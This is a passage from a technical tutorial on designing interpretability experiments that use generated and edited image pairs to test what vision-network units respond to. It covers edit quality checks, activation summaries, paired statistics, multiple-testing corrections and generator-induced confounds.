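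CLIP_dir = (ΔT · ΔI) / (‖ΔT‖ ‖ΔI‖)

A score of 1 would mean that the images changed in exactly the same direction as the captions. Unrelated changes lower the score. If ΔI has a component of length s in the direction of ΔT and a component of length r at right angles to it, the score is s/√(s² + r²). With s = 1, a small unrelated change of r = 0.5 gives 0.89, and a large one of r = 2 gives 0.45. So a pair in which the background changed along with the animal should score lower than a pair in which only the animal changed.

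But the score can only penalise changes that affect CLIP's vectors. If the fox turns its head, those vectors may barely change, while a unit that responds to snouts could react strongly. The formula also ignores the size of the change, so two images that differ only slightly can score well if the vectors change in the right direction. If the units under study belong to CLIP, as some of MAIA's did, it would be safer to select the pairs with a different model, because selecting with CLIP favours images that differ in ways CLIP already registers.

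Annotators then chose which of the two captions better fit each of the 34,820 selected images. They could also answer "both" or "neither".

| Image generated from | Correct caption | Wrong caption | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 79.1% | 8.2% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Changed caption | 67.3% | 18.4% | 10.7% | 3.6% |

Le and colleagues suggest that images from the changed caption did worse because Prompt-to-Prompt ties them to the original image, so some new details don't appear. The mechanism that preserves the background can also preserve the rabbit.

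Comparing a unit's activations on two images requires both images to match their prompts. The percentages in the table imply that between 46% and 67% of the pairs did. Le and colleagues wanted the images mainly for testing and training other models, and found that mismatched images did no harm in training. But in a test of a single unit, if the "bear" image still shows a rabbit, the two activations would be similar, and the experimenter might conclude that the unit doesn't distinguish bears from rabbits.

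### Changes that editors miss

The tools available to MAIA in 2024 sometimes failed to make the requested change. The generator misplaced attributes, and the editor typically had trouble with requests that depended on other objects in the image and with unusual replacements, such as turning a person into a vase. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that these errors sometimes led MAIA to a wrong description. This seriously limits this kind of experiment, because the dataset exemplars often lack unusual combinations.

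Later editors handle more requests but still have trouble with geometry. Zeng and colleagues made 100 image pairs for each of eight concepts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025) for emotion, age, cleanness, disorder and colour. It often got changes in depth, size and left-right position wrong, so they switched to Gemini 3 Pro Image and Reve for those. An experiment that moves the rabbit from beside the fox to behind it could run into the same problem.

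Zeng and colleagues wrote editing instructions much longer than "replace the dog with a lion". The instruction to make a person look sad lists what must stay the same, including identity, pose, hair, clothing, background and lighting, and allows only the facial expression to change. The instructions for size and position add that the image must contain exactly one subject, because an editor moving an object may leave the original in place and draw a second one. They inspected every pair by eye and had to redo fewer than 5% of the edits.

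Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *From Pixels to Concepts*. They used the newer Nano Banana 2 to make misleading images, such as a suitcase with a giraffe's markings or a teddy bear in the snow, and kept only 2,146 of 48,423 (4.4%). This isn't the editor's success rate, because a language model wrote the instructions, some of which were implausible, and reviewers also rejected images in which the object's outline no longer fitted. At the end, at least two of three experts had to approve each image. Still, the gap between the two projects suggests it's risky to assume a failure rate without checking the particular kind of edit.

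### Changes that nobody asked for

An editor can make the requested change and alter the rest of the picture too. *ConserveEdit* (2026) measured this for Qwen-Image-Edit on 1,053 edits from MagicBrush, a dataset in which people marked the region that each instruction should affect. The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is:

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

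where MSE is the mean squared difference between corresponding pixels. Higher values mean closer images. Outside the marked region, one edit left a PSNR of 12.1 decibels, which corresponds to a typical difference of about a quarter of the full brightness range. At 30 decibels the difference would be about 3%.

Some of that difference may be harmless. If an editor shifts or enlarges the picture slightly, every edge moves and the PSNR falls sharply, although the scene looks the same. A small shift might barely change the activation of a unit that takes the maximum over all positions. But the figure does show that even a recent editor changes the surrounding pixels.

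Other editors do better, though the evidence is limited. In *SatEdit* (2026), Nano Banana 2 changed the surrounding image least of the systems compared and Qwen-Image-Edit changed more, but the test used only 20 images. *MIEScore* (2026) found that, in edits combining several source images, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Wan2.7-Image preserved the originals' attributes most consistently.

*A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions. When asked to add a bob cut, for example, models often straightened the hair as well, presumably because the two go together in their training images. Such a change is worse for the experimenter than random drift because it recurs across pairs, so averaging over more images doesn't remove it. Quality also dropped with each successive edit, which is a reason to make every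 version from the same original rather than from an earlier edit.

### Checking a pair before using it

First, each image must show the change its caption requested. To check this, an experimenter can ask a vision-language model which animals are in the image, how many there are and what time of day it is. The model should see one image at a time and shouldn't be told the caption, because a question that reveals it, such as "Is this a bear?", may lead the model to agree. MAIA takes a similar precaution when it asks a copy of its language model with no record of the experiment to describe an image. But that description covers only the highlighted region, so it could miss a second fox in the background.

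The next step is to compare everything outside the edited region. Comparing the whole images doesn't help much because, as *Agent Banana* (2026) points out, measures such as PSNR then penalise the wanted change as well as damage to the background. The experimenter needs a mask that covers the rabbit in one image and the bear in the other, which can be drawn by a segmentation model, a model that outlines named objects. Widening the mask by a few pixels allows for fur and soft edges. *ConserveEdit* adds a margin of 8 pixels to images 512 pixels wide.

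*Edit-GRPO* (2026) computes the share of pixels that stay nearly the same, PSNR, and LPIPS on the area outside the mask. LPIPS compares the images using the internal features of a neural network, so it comes closer to how different they look. The method discards cases where the mask covers less than 1% of the image, since the segmentation model has probably missed the object, and cases where less than 5% of the image lies outside the mask, since hardly anything is left to compare.

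That second rule would exclude many changes from night to sunrise, which alter the light on nearly every pixel. For captions A and C, it makes sense to check whether the fox, the rabbit and the screen keep their shapes and positions. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) compares the objects that should stay the same using both raw pixel differences and features from DINO, a vision model trained without labels. DINO features should tolerate a change of light better than raw pixels do, although a large enough change will affect them too.

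A vision-language model can look for differences that are hard to put into a formula. *GEditBench v2* (2026) gives such a model the original picture and two edited versions, and instructs it to choose the one that preserved more. The model is told to ignore the requested edit and judge only whether anything else changed, including the style or mood. This is convenient for picking the best of several attempts, but the winner may still be a poor match. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) combines a judgement from GPT-4.1 with SSIM, a measure of similarity in local brightness, contrast and structure, computed outside the mask.

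A good preservation score means little by itself, since an editor that does nothing preserves the image perfectly. *SatEdit* warns that cautious edits can score well even when the requested change is incomplete. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (2025) therefore scores the requested change and the preservation of everything else separately, and a pair of images should have to pass both tests.

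Inspecting images by eye is worthwhile but has limits. When Lovering and Pavlick asked 150 people to sort the study's drawn patterns into classes, the majority answer was right only 63% of the time, mostly because people couldn't easily tell clean outlines from fuzzy ones, although the networks could. Two backgrounds that look identical to a person may therefore still differ in a way that affects a unit.

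If an edit has also changed the background, the experimenter can sometimes repair the pair by copying only the masked region from the edited image into the original. *ConserveEdit* does this, leaving every pixel outside the mask unchanged. However, the result may have a visible seam, or a bear's shadow may stop at the edge of the mask. Liang and colleagues apply the same principle in reverse when they change a background, and reject the image if any pixel of the object changes. This isolates the effect of the background but can make the image look odd, since a fox kept from a night scene would still have moonlit fur at sunrise.

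None of these measures has a standard threshold, and a sensible one depends on the unit. The experimenter should choose a threshold before anyone looks at the activations. Otherwise it's too easy to find fault with the pairs that contradict the hypothesis and overlook the same faults in those that support it.

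## Measuring the difference in activation

A well-matched pair of images produces two activation maps. To measure how much the unit's response changed, the experimenter turns each map into a number and subtracts one from the other. The experimenter then repeats the comparison with enough images to see how much of the difference could be due to chance.

### From a map to a number

Let m_ij be the unit's value at row i and column j of a map with H rows and W columns. The two usual summaries are the maximum and the mean:

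a_max = max_ij m_ij

a_mean = (1/HW) · Σ_ij m_ij

MAIA uses the maximum. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, a method for scoring descriptions of units with generated images, use the mean.

The choice of measure can determine whether an effect shows up. For example, a hypothetical unit might return 6 wherever there is fur and 0 everywhere else on a map of 7 by 7 positions. Fur covers 6 positions for the fox, 4 for a rabbit, 12 for a bear and none for a parked car.

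| Beside the fox | Positions with fur | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 10 | 6 | 1.22 |
| Bear | 18 | 6 | 2.20 |
| Parked car | 6 | 6 | 0.73 |

The maximum is the same in all three images because the fox alone is enough to produce it. An experimenter who looked only at the maximum would conclude that the second object makes no difference. The mean does change, but it is 80% higher for the bear than for the rabbit because the bear takes up more of the picture. This looks like a preference for bears, even though the unit responds equally strongly to both.

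A strong response to something small can also barely change the mean. If a unit responds to a rabbit's eye, its value at one position might rise from 2 to 9. The maximum then rises by 7 but the mean by only 0.14, and slight changes at the other 48 positions could cancel out the rise in the mean.

One reasonable rule is to use the same summary the network uses. ResNet classifiers average each map of their last convolutional layer before they compute a label, so the rest of the network receives only the mean for those units. In earlier layers, neither summary captures everything, because later filters take the whole map as input. For those layers it's worth computing both, provided the experimenter decides beforehand which one will count as the result.

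Rounding can also affect the measured difference. MAIA's documentation describes the maximum as an integer. If the program drops the decimals, a fall from 6.9 to 6.1 would show as no change, while a fall from 7.0 to 6.9 would show as a drop of 1.

### What the map adds

The map for the fox and the rabbit would show two bright regions, so the experimenter would see that the fox could be responsible for the maximum. The experimenter can also remove the effect of size by averaging the map within the outline of the second animal. For the fur unit, this average is 6 for both the rabbit and the bear.

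If the two images have the same layout, subtracting one map from the other shows where the response changed. A drop over the second animal fits the idea that the rabbit mattered. A drop over the cinema screen suggests that the generator altered the screen as well. But in late layers each position draws on a large part of the image, so replacing the rabbit could also change values some distance away.

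The images that MAIA gets back are less informative than the activation maps themselves. Rott Shaham and colleagues darken every position where the activation falls below a given percentile. If the program sets that cut-off separately for each image, even a very weak response gets a bright patch, which shows where the response was strongest but not how strong it was.

### Differences within a seed

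Suppose the experimenter generates captions A and B from the same n seeds. For each seed s, the paired difference is d_s = a(A_s) − a(B_s), where a is the chosen summary. The estimate of the effect is the mean of these differences, d̄, and its standard error measures how much that mean would typically vary from one set of seeds to another:

SE = s_d / √n, where s_d = √( Σ_s (d_s − d̄)² / (n − 1) )

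The table below applies this to all four fox captions with four shared seeds. The activations are invented.

| Seed | A: rabbit, night | B: bear, night | C: rabbit, sunrise | D: bear, sunrise | A−C | A−B | C−D | (A−B)−(C−D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
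| Mean | 7 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard error | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Changing night to sunrise lowers the activation by 4.5 (standard error 0.29), and changing the rabbit to a bear lowers it by 0.5 (standard error 0.20). The means follow the pattern high, high, low, low, which matches the earlier table's prediction for a unit that responds to the night sky.

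The pairing makes a large difference to the second result. Treating A and B as two unrelated sets of images would give a standard error of √(s_A²/4 + s_B²/4) = 0.68, which is larger than the effect. Seed 1 gave high activations for both captions and seed 2 gave low ones, perhaps because one sky had more stars than the other. Subtracting within each seed removes that shared variation. Pairing helps only if the seed affects both images in a similar way, and here the correlation between A and B is 0.94.

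With only four differences, the standard error is a rough estimate. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the mean, compared with about 2 for a large sample. The interval is 3.6 to 5.4 for the time of day and −0.15 to 1.15 for the animal. The animal interval includes zero, so these four pairs don't rule out that the rabbit and the bear have the same effect. With ten seeds and the same mean and spread, that interval would be about 0.2 to 0.8.

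### Main effects and the interaction

A−B measures the effect of the animal at night only, and C−D measures it at sunrise. The main effect of the animal is the average of the two, and the main effect of the time of day is the average of A−C and B−D:

Animal: [(A−B) + (C−D)] / 2

Time of day: [(A−C) + (B−D)] / 2

In the example the main effects are again 0.5 and 4.5, but the standard error for the animal falls to 0.10. With caption D included, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 and excludes zero, which the interval from A and B alone did not. Some of this precision is luck, because in seed 4 a small A−B happened to occur with a large C−D. If the two differences had been unrelated, the standard error would have been about 0.14.

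The interaction, (A−B)−(C−D), measures how much the animal's effect depends on the time of day. Its sign helps identify units that combine concepts. Suppose a unit returns 7 when it responds and 2 when it doesn't. If it responds to a rabbit only under a night sky, the interaction is (7−2)−(2−2) = 5. If it responds to a rabbit or a night sky, the interaction is (7−7)−(7−2) = −5. In both cases the main effect of the animal is 2.5, although replacing the rabbit changes the activation by either 5 or 0, depending on the time of day. The experimenter should therefore look at the interaction before interpreting the main effects.

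In the numerical example, the mean interaction is exactly 0, but this is weak evidence that there is no interaction. The standard error is 0.35 and the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.1, so the animal's effect could be a point larger or smaller at night than at sunrise. Estimating an interaction precisely generally takes more images than estimating a main effect. When A−B and C−D vary independently and by similar amounts, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the main effect.

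### Why one image per caption isn't enough

One image per caption, as in MAIA's sample code, is too few to compute a standard error, and the measured effects depend on which image the generator produces. Seed 2 alone would give an animal effect of 1 and an interaction of 0.5, while seed 4 alone would give an animal effect of 0 and an interaction of −1.

Comparing single images is even less reliable without a shared seed. If the experimenter got the second image for A and the first for B, the activations would be 6 and 7.5, and the bear would seem to raise the activation by 1.5. The large effect of the time of day would still show, since the lowest value for A is twice the highest value for C. But an experimenter with one image of each could not tell that a difference of 4.5 was large compared with the usual variation. Rott Shaham and colleagues list drawing conclusions from small samples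 among the common pitfalls that MAIA still needs human steering to avoid.

More seeds can't replace varied base scenes, however, because the images from all four seeds show a fox at a cinema. With several scenes, the right procedure is to average the differences within each scene, then compute the standard error from those averages. For a claim about night skies in general, twenty seeds in each of five scenes would count as five observations.

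### What the mean difference estimates

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a similar quantity for the output of an image classifier. For a concept C₀ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is:

CaCE(C₀, f) = E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 1)] − E_g[f(I) | do(C₀ = 0)]

Here f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and E_g is the average over images from a process g. do(C₀ = 1) means that someone puts the concept into the image, rather than selecting images that already contain it. They also give a version for concepts with more than two values, which suits a choice between a rabbit and a bear. If f is a unit's activation and g is the text-to-image model, the mean paired difference estimates this effect.

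Their simplest experiment shows why the "do" matters. Each image contained one red or green bar, and a classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars were red. When the experimenters changed only the colour of each bar, the average effect on the classifier's output was 0.00. Its average output still differed by 0.21 between red images and green images because red bars were more often horizontal, so that difference alone might suggest that the classifier used colour.

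Goyal and colleagues also tested two methods that use a generator to make the change. The generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that builds an image from a list of random numbers and, in this case, labels for the class and the concept. The first method generated both images from the same random numbers, much like using the same seed for two prompts. The second compared an original image with a generated counterpart. On a more biased set of bars, where the true effect was 0.58, the first method gave 0.59 and the second 0.30. For objects pasted into photographs of bathrooms and showers, the true effect was 0.69 and the estimates were 0.65 and 0.35. Both methods came close on coloured digits, but the other results are a further reason to generate both images instead of comparing an original with a generated one.

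The definition assumes that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. If adding the bear also hides part of the sky, each paired difference is the effect of the bear plus the effect of the missing sky. If that happens in every pair, using more seeds reduces the standard error but not the bias.

The result also depends on the generator g. An effect of 4.5 was measured on night skies from one generator, and another might produce skies with fewer stars.

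Two checks can expose a faulty procedure, though passing them doesn't prove that it works. Goyal and colleagues first measured the effect of a concept that had to matter, the digit itself in a digit classifier, and got 0.152 where they expected a value close to the upper limit of 0.2. They then measured the effect of a meaningless, randomly assigned label and got 0.003. When testing units, the first check could use the unit that gives a classifier's score for "rabbit", whose activation should change when a bear replaces the rabbit. The second could replace "movie" with "film" in the caption, which should change the activation very little.

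### How large is large?

An effect of 4.5 might be large for one unit and small for another, because units differ in their usual range. To compare effect sizes across units, researchers commonly divide each effect by the standard deviation of the unit's activations on natural images. If that were 1.5 for the unit in the example, the effect of the time of day would be 3 standard deviations and that of the animal 0.33. Dividing by the standard error instead measures how sure the experimenter can be that there is an effect at all. With enough seeds, even a tiny effect will be many standard errors from zero.

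The scaled figure depends on which natural images are used. A unit that responds to something rare will barely activate on most photographs, so its standard deviation will be small and almost any response will look large. The figure can also mislead when comparing models. When Kopf and colleagues generated images of the correct class for output units, the average activation was 6.5 standard deviations above that on ordinary photographs in ResNet-18 and 13.1 in a vision transformer. The units separated the two sets of images almost perfectly in both models, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the transformer's units were twice as good at recognising their class.

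Another problem is that limits on a unit's range can create a misleading interaction. Many networks, for example, replace negative values with zero. Suppose a unit starts from −3 and adds 4 for a night sky and 2 for a rabbit. Before the network replaces negative values, the values for A, B, C and D are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the interaction is zero. Afterwards they are 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 2. The rabbit now seems to matter only at night, although the unit just adds up its inputs. If possible, the experimenter should record the values before the network cuts them off.

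A ceiling can hide effects in the same way. When a classifier turns a score into a probability with the logistic function, raising the score from 0 to 2 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 moves it only from 0.98 to 0.998. MAIA's artificial units also have a ceiling because they return a confidence value. A base scene with a middling activation leaves room for the activation to rise or fall.

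Even without a ceiling, starting from a unit's strongest images makes the effect of an edit hard to interpret. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) checked some of the labels from *LINE*, a method that searches for the description with the highest activation, by asking an image editor to remove the labelled object from photographs that activated the unit strongly. For two units, removing a volcano or a steam train brought the activation close to zero. But such photographs rank highly partly because of incidental details that raise the activation, so almost any edit would probably lower it. Removing something else of similar size from the same photographs would show how much of the drop comes from editing in general.

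### Comparing with random images

CoSy takes a different approach from minimal pairs. Given a description such as "polka dots", it generates a set of images from it, typically 50, and compares the unit's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. Call the control activations A₀ and those on the generated images A₁. The first score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC:

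AUC = (number of pairs a in A₀, b in A₁ with a < b) / (|A₀| · |A₁|)

This is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph. A score of 1 means that every generated image beats every photograph, and 0.5 is what chance would give. The second score is the normalised mean difference, which Kopf and colleagues call the mean activation difference, or MAD:

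MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / (standard deviation of A₀)

Both scores were tested on output units of four classifiers, where the correct description is the class name. Correct names had average AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. The normalised difference was at least 6.5 for correct names and close to zero for random ones. So both scores can separate correct descriptions from unrelated ones.

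Zaigrajew and colleagues note that AUC often saturates, and they guide their search with the plain mean activation on generated images. In a test by Kopf and colleagues with ten seeds and six classes, the average AUC was 0.998 and barely changed from seed to seed. That is reassuring about the generator, but a score so close to its maximum has little room to vary. The formula also counts ties as failures, so a unit that returned exactly zero for every image would score 0, where most definitions of AUC would give 0.5.

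Applied to the fox captions, the same formula misses the size of the difference in activation and the pairing of images by seed. If C is the control set, A scores 1, and would still score 1 if all its activations doubled. If B is the control set, A scores only 0.56, because the formula compares every rabbit image with every bear image, regardless of seed. When only images with the same seed are compared, the rabbit image had a higher activation than the bear image for three seeds and an equal activation for the fourth.

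More importantly, the two comparisons measure different things. Suppose the night-sky unit in the example has a mean activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on ordinary photographs. The description "a fox and a rabbit watching a movie under a starry night sky" would get a normalised difference of (7 − 1)/1.5 = 4, an excellent score. Most of that score comes from the night sky, but the score can't show this because random photographs differ from the generated images in every element at once. Minimal pairs can show which element matters, but a reliable difference between rabbit and bear doesn't show that either animal activates the unit strongly relative to its usual activation.

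The comparison with photographs also mixes in the difference between real and generated images. Kopf and colleagues found slightly higher activations for generated images of the same class, but in the earlier comparison of real and generated scenes, activations were lower for the generated ones. Whether generated images raise or lower activation therefore seems to depend on the units and the generator. Kopf and colleagues' standard prompt for objects also asks for a close-up, in which the object fills more of the picture. This may raise the mean activation over positions even if the unit's peak response stays the same.

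In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by deleting labels from a correct concept or adding extra ones, and checking whether the score fell as it should. Five measures passed, but CoSy's two measures, AUC and the mean difference, did not. Both can fail to penalize descriptions that are too narrow or too broad, and the researchers advise against relying on either alone. For example, if a unit responds to pets, generated images of dogs would activate it about as much as generated images of pets in general, so "dog" would score about as well as "pet". Replacing a dog with a cat in the same scene would reveal the mistake, because the activation would stay high.

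### Testing many units or many edits

Researchers often run the same comparison on a whole layer. For each unit they compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of the units that the change doesn't affect will still appear to respond to it. In a layer of 512 units, that could be about 26 false discoveries. Trying many edits on one unit also produces false discoveries. If none of twelve edits affects the unit and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one p-value falls below the threshold is 46%.

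The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 512 units, the threshold becomes about 0.0001. The night-sky effect in the example has a p-value of about 0.0006 with four seeds, so even an effect that large would fail. Surveys of whole layers therefore need more seeds or a less strict rule, such as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the units reported. This is often acceptable if someone will examine each of those units afterwards.

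Some tests can't reach statistical significance with so few pairs. Zaigrajew and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. With four pairs, its smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125, which occurs when all four differences have the same sign. It takes at least six pairs to get below 0.05.

They used the test to compare LINE with three other methods, pairing the scores by unit. With six combinations of model and training data and the two CoSy scores, that makes 36 tests, of which 35 had p-values below 0.05. Bonferroni's correction would lower the threshold to 0.0014, leaving 32 significant. Holm's correction gives the same protection but relaxes the threshold step by step, from 0.05/36 for the smallest p-value to 0.05/35 for the next and so on, and all 35 would remain significant. The correction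 hardly affects the conclusion here, because most p-values were below 0.0001.

Corrections for multiple testing work only if the experimenter counts every test, including edits that showed no effect. Adding seeds until a difference passes the threshold is also misleading, because chance alone will eventually produce one. It is safer to use the first round only to find promising units, then retest them with new seeds and a fixed number of images. The effects will usually be smaller the second time, because the first round tends to pick units whose differences looked larger by chance.

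## What else changes when one word changes

Suppose every image fits its prompt, the pairs are otherwise well matched, and changing night to sunrise lowers the activation by about 4.5 with every seed. The unit clearly responds to something in that change, but it may not be the night sky. Rewording the caption can remove the stars and keep the darkness, but a change from night to day still alters brightness, colour and contrast together, so more seeds can't show which of them the unit responds to.

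### Light, colour, size and fur

To separate a concept from something that normally comes with it, the experimenter needs an image that has one without the other. For the fox captions, these controls would help:

| Change | What else changes | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Night to sunrise | Brightness | The fox and the rabbit in a dark room without windows |
| Night to sunrise | Colour | The night image, recoloured from blue to orange |
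| Night to sunrise | Contrast | The sunrise image, adjusted to the contrast of the night image |
| Rabbit to bear | Size | A bear that takes up no more of the picture than the rabbit did |
| Rabbit to bear | Texture | Smooth stone statues of a rabbit and a bear |
| Rabbit to bear | Area covered by fur | A rabbit close to the camera, with as much visible fur as the bear |

The dark room is most informative if the activation stays high, because darkness is then enough without any sky. A drop is harder to interpret because the room also lacks a horizon and open space, and the activation may depend on one of those.

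An ordinary image program can make the colour and contrast controls without a generator, so every object stays where it was. The simplest version turns both images grey. If the difference between night and sunrise survives, the unit doesn't need colour to tell them apart. For brightness and contrast, the program can give the sunrise image the same average and spread of pixel values as the night image:

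x′ = (x − μ_C) · σ_A/σ_C + μ_A

Here x is a pixel's brightness in the sunrise image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in images A and C. Suppose the sunrise image has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the night image has a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A sunrise pixel of 0.8 then becomes 0.25, and one of 0.4 becomes 0.05. If the adjusted sunrise image activates the unit as strongly as the night image does, "dark scenes" describes the unit better than "night skies".

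The formula would turn a pixel of 0.2 into −0.05, which the program has to raise to 0, so the darkest details disappear. A sunrise as dark as midnight also looks odd, and the unit may react to that. Brightening the night image to match the sunrise is a useful second test, because the two adjusted images are odd in different ways.

Size is probably the first thing to check for the bear. If the bear covers three times the rabbit's area, it has to shrink to 1/√3, or about 58%, of its height to match. Asking the generator for a bear cub is easier, but a cub has a rounder face than an adult bear and looks more like a rabbit in other ways too. It is better to vary animal and size independently, using a small rabbit, a large rabbit, a small bear and a large bear. The average difference between the animals then excludes the difference in size.

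Li and colleagues describe a case in which their agent, SAIA, identified the wrong feature. One of their test models detected benches and gave its full score if the bench was wooden or stood on a beach. SAIA concluded that the model preferred "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Li and colleagues suggest this was because such benches are often made of wood. A metal park bench with a backrest or a plain wooden bench in a hallway would have tested the conclusion.

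### What generators add unasked

Changing one word in a prompt can also change things in the image that the word doesn't require. Image generators learn from captioned images in which some things often appear together, and they fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Changing a word to "bear" should add fur, but it may also add pine trees, even if the prompt sets the scene in a cinema.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, measured what else changes in an image when the prompt specifies a person's gender. They took captions containing "person" or "people", made one copy with "woman" or "women" and another with "man" or "men", and generated all three images from the same seed. They then used a detection model to list the objects in each image. Objects named in the caption appeared about equally often whatever the gender, with no significant difference in most of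 the tests, but objects the caption didn't name appeared at different rates in all five sets of prompts.

For each object, they computed the share of its appearances that came from the "man" prompts, where 0.5 means no difference. In images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 based on one set of captions, the share was 0.91 for baseball teams, 0.31 for children and 0.22 for salad. Replacing "man" with "woman" would therefore tend to raise the activation of a unit that responds to plates of food, and an experimenter who looked only at the captions might conclude that the unit responds to women.

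More seeds don't solve this. Wu and colleagues also generated images with 1,000 seeds from a single caption about a person watching balloons fall, and the unnamed objects still differed by gender. Naming more of the scene does help, as they advise users to do. "A fox and a bear watch a movie in an empty car park" leaves less room for pine trees than the original caption, as long as the rabbit's caption mentions the same car park.

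A neutral word can also produce images that aren't neutral. In all three versions of Stable Diffusion tested, from 1.4 to 2.1, images for "person" were closer to those for "man" than to those for "woman". The gap was small. With version 1.4 and one set of captions, the average similarity in DINO's features was 0.576 for person and man, and 0.543 for person and woman. But the "person" images were closer to the "man" images on every dataset, so "a person" is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of "a woman". These models are old, but MAIA's generator belongs to the same family.

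Image editing has similar problems. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows an example in which an earlier method for turning young faces into old ones left dark patches on some women's chins. Older men in the dataset were more likely to have beards, and the method had apparently learned to add a little beard when it added age. On such images, a unit that responds to beards might seem to respond to age. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that text prompts alone were inadequate for changing a single attribute in faces and brain scans, and adds a trained module to the generator to keep the attributes separate.

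Better generators may not remove the difficulty, because many controls require combinations that rarely occur. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tested recent models, including FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image, on ordinary prompts and on prompts that contradict how the world normally works. The models that did best on the ordinary prompts did not always have a matching advantage on the contradictory ones. A dark sunrise is contradictory in this sense, which is another reason to create the image by adjusting pixels.

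Before testing any unit, the experimenter can check what else a generator tends to change when one word changes. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) changes one attribute in a prompt, such as gender, and uses a model that answers questions about images to measure how other attributes, such as age and ethnicity, shift. The same procedure would work for the fox captions. Fifty images per caption would be enough to show whether trees, snow or water appear far more often with the bear than with the rabbit.

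### Testing an agent with a faulty generator

Li and colleagues noticed that their generator almost always drew a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie". This matters for an agent like SAIA, which writes its own prompts and may not check the pictures. The researchers ran two tests of how well it handles generator faults.

One test replaced half of SAIA's prompts with empty text, so that the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials, and either changed its approach or ignored the bad images. This fault is easy to spot, because a picture of a mountain is clearly wrong when the prompt asked for a tie. A bias is harder to spot. If the generator tends to draw men when asked for a person in a tie, no single image reveals the bias, because each one matches the prompt.

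The other test dealt directly with bias, using a model that detected ties but relied on a man wearing them. The researchers replaced "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of cases and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right attribute at every setting, but it needed more rounds of experiments when the generator was biased towards men.

The delay makes sense because if every tie is on a man, every picture of a tie scores high, and SAIA has no low-scoring picture to compare them with. When 75% of the pictures show men, the chance that ten in a row do is about 6%, so a low-scoring picture of a woman will probably turn up soon. At 100%, SAIA gets a picture of a woman only if its prompt specifies one or it edits an existing image.

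This result is encouraging, but it covers only one detector and one familiar stereotype. Gender bias is discussed widely in a language model's training data, so the model will probably propose a prompt with a woman. It may be less likely to check whether the image generator puts every rabbit on grass.

### What the caption doesn't mention

An image may contain trees even if its caption doesn't mention them. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this as a problem of missing labels. Methods that score descriptions with generated images count an image as showing a concept if it came from a prompt for that concept, and as not showing it otherwise. Some images from other prompts will show the concept anyway.

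The effect on a measured difference is easy to work out. Suppose a unit returns h when there are trees and l when there are none. Trees appear in a share p of the images whose caption asks for them and in a share q of the images whose caption doesn't. The expected difference between the two sets is:

(p − q) · (h − l)

With h = 7 and l = 2, the true effect of trees is 5. If every image in the first set has trees and 40% of the images in the second set do, the measured difference is only 3.

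The same formula shows how missing labels can create a false effect. Suppose trees appear in 60% of the sunrise images and 20% of the night images, although neither caption mentions them. The tree unit's response would then be 0.4 × 5 = 2 higher for sunrise, even if the unit did not respond to the time of day.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that missing labels barely change the usual scores for methods that compare generated images with ordinary photographs. If 1% of the photographs contain trees, the difference in the example falls only from 5 to 4.95. For the same reason, "dog" scores about as high as "pet" for a unit that responds to pets.

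They illustrate the trade-off between narrow and broad descriptions with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The pet unit responds to the dogs and the cat. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the unit, and recall is the share of pictures activating the unit that fit the description. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 2/3, while "animal" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. Generating images from a description measures precision only. To measure recall, the experimenter has to start from images that activate the unit and check whether the description fits them. One of the remedies they suggest is to combine the two in an F1 score:

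F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.8 for "dog", 0.67 for "animal" and 1 for "pet".

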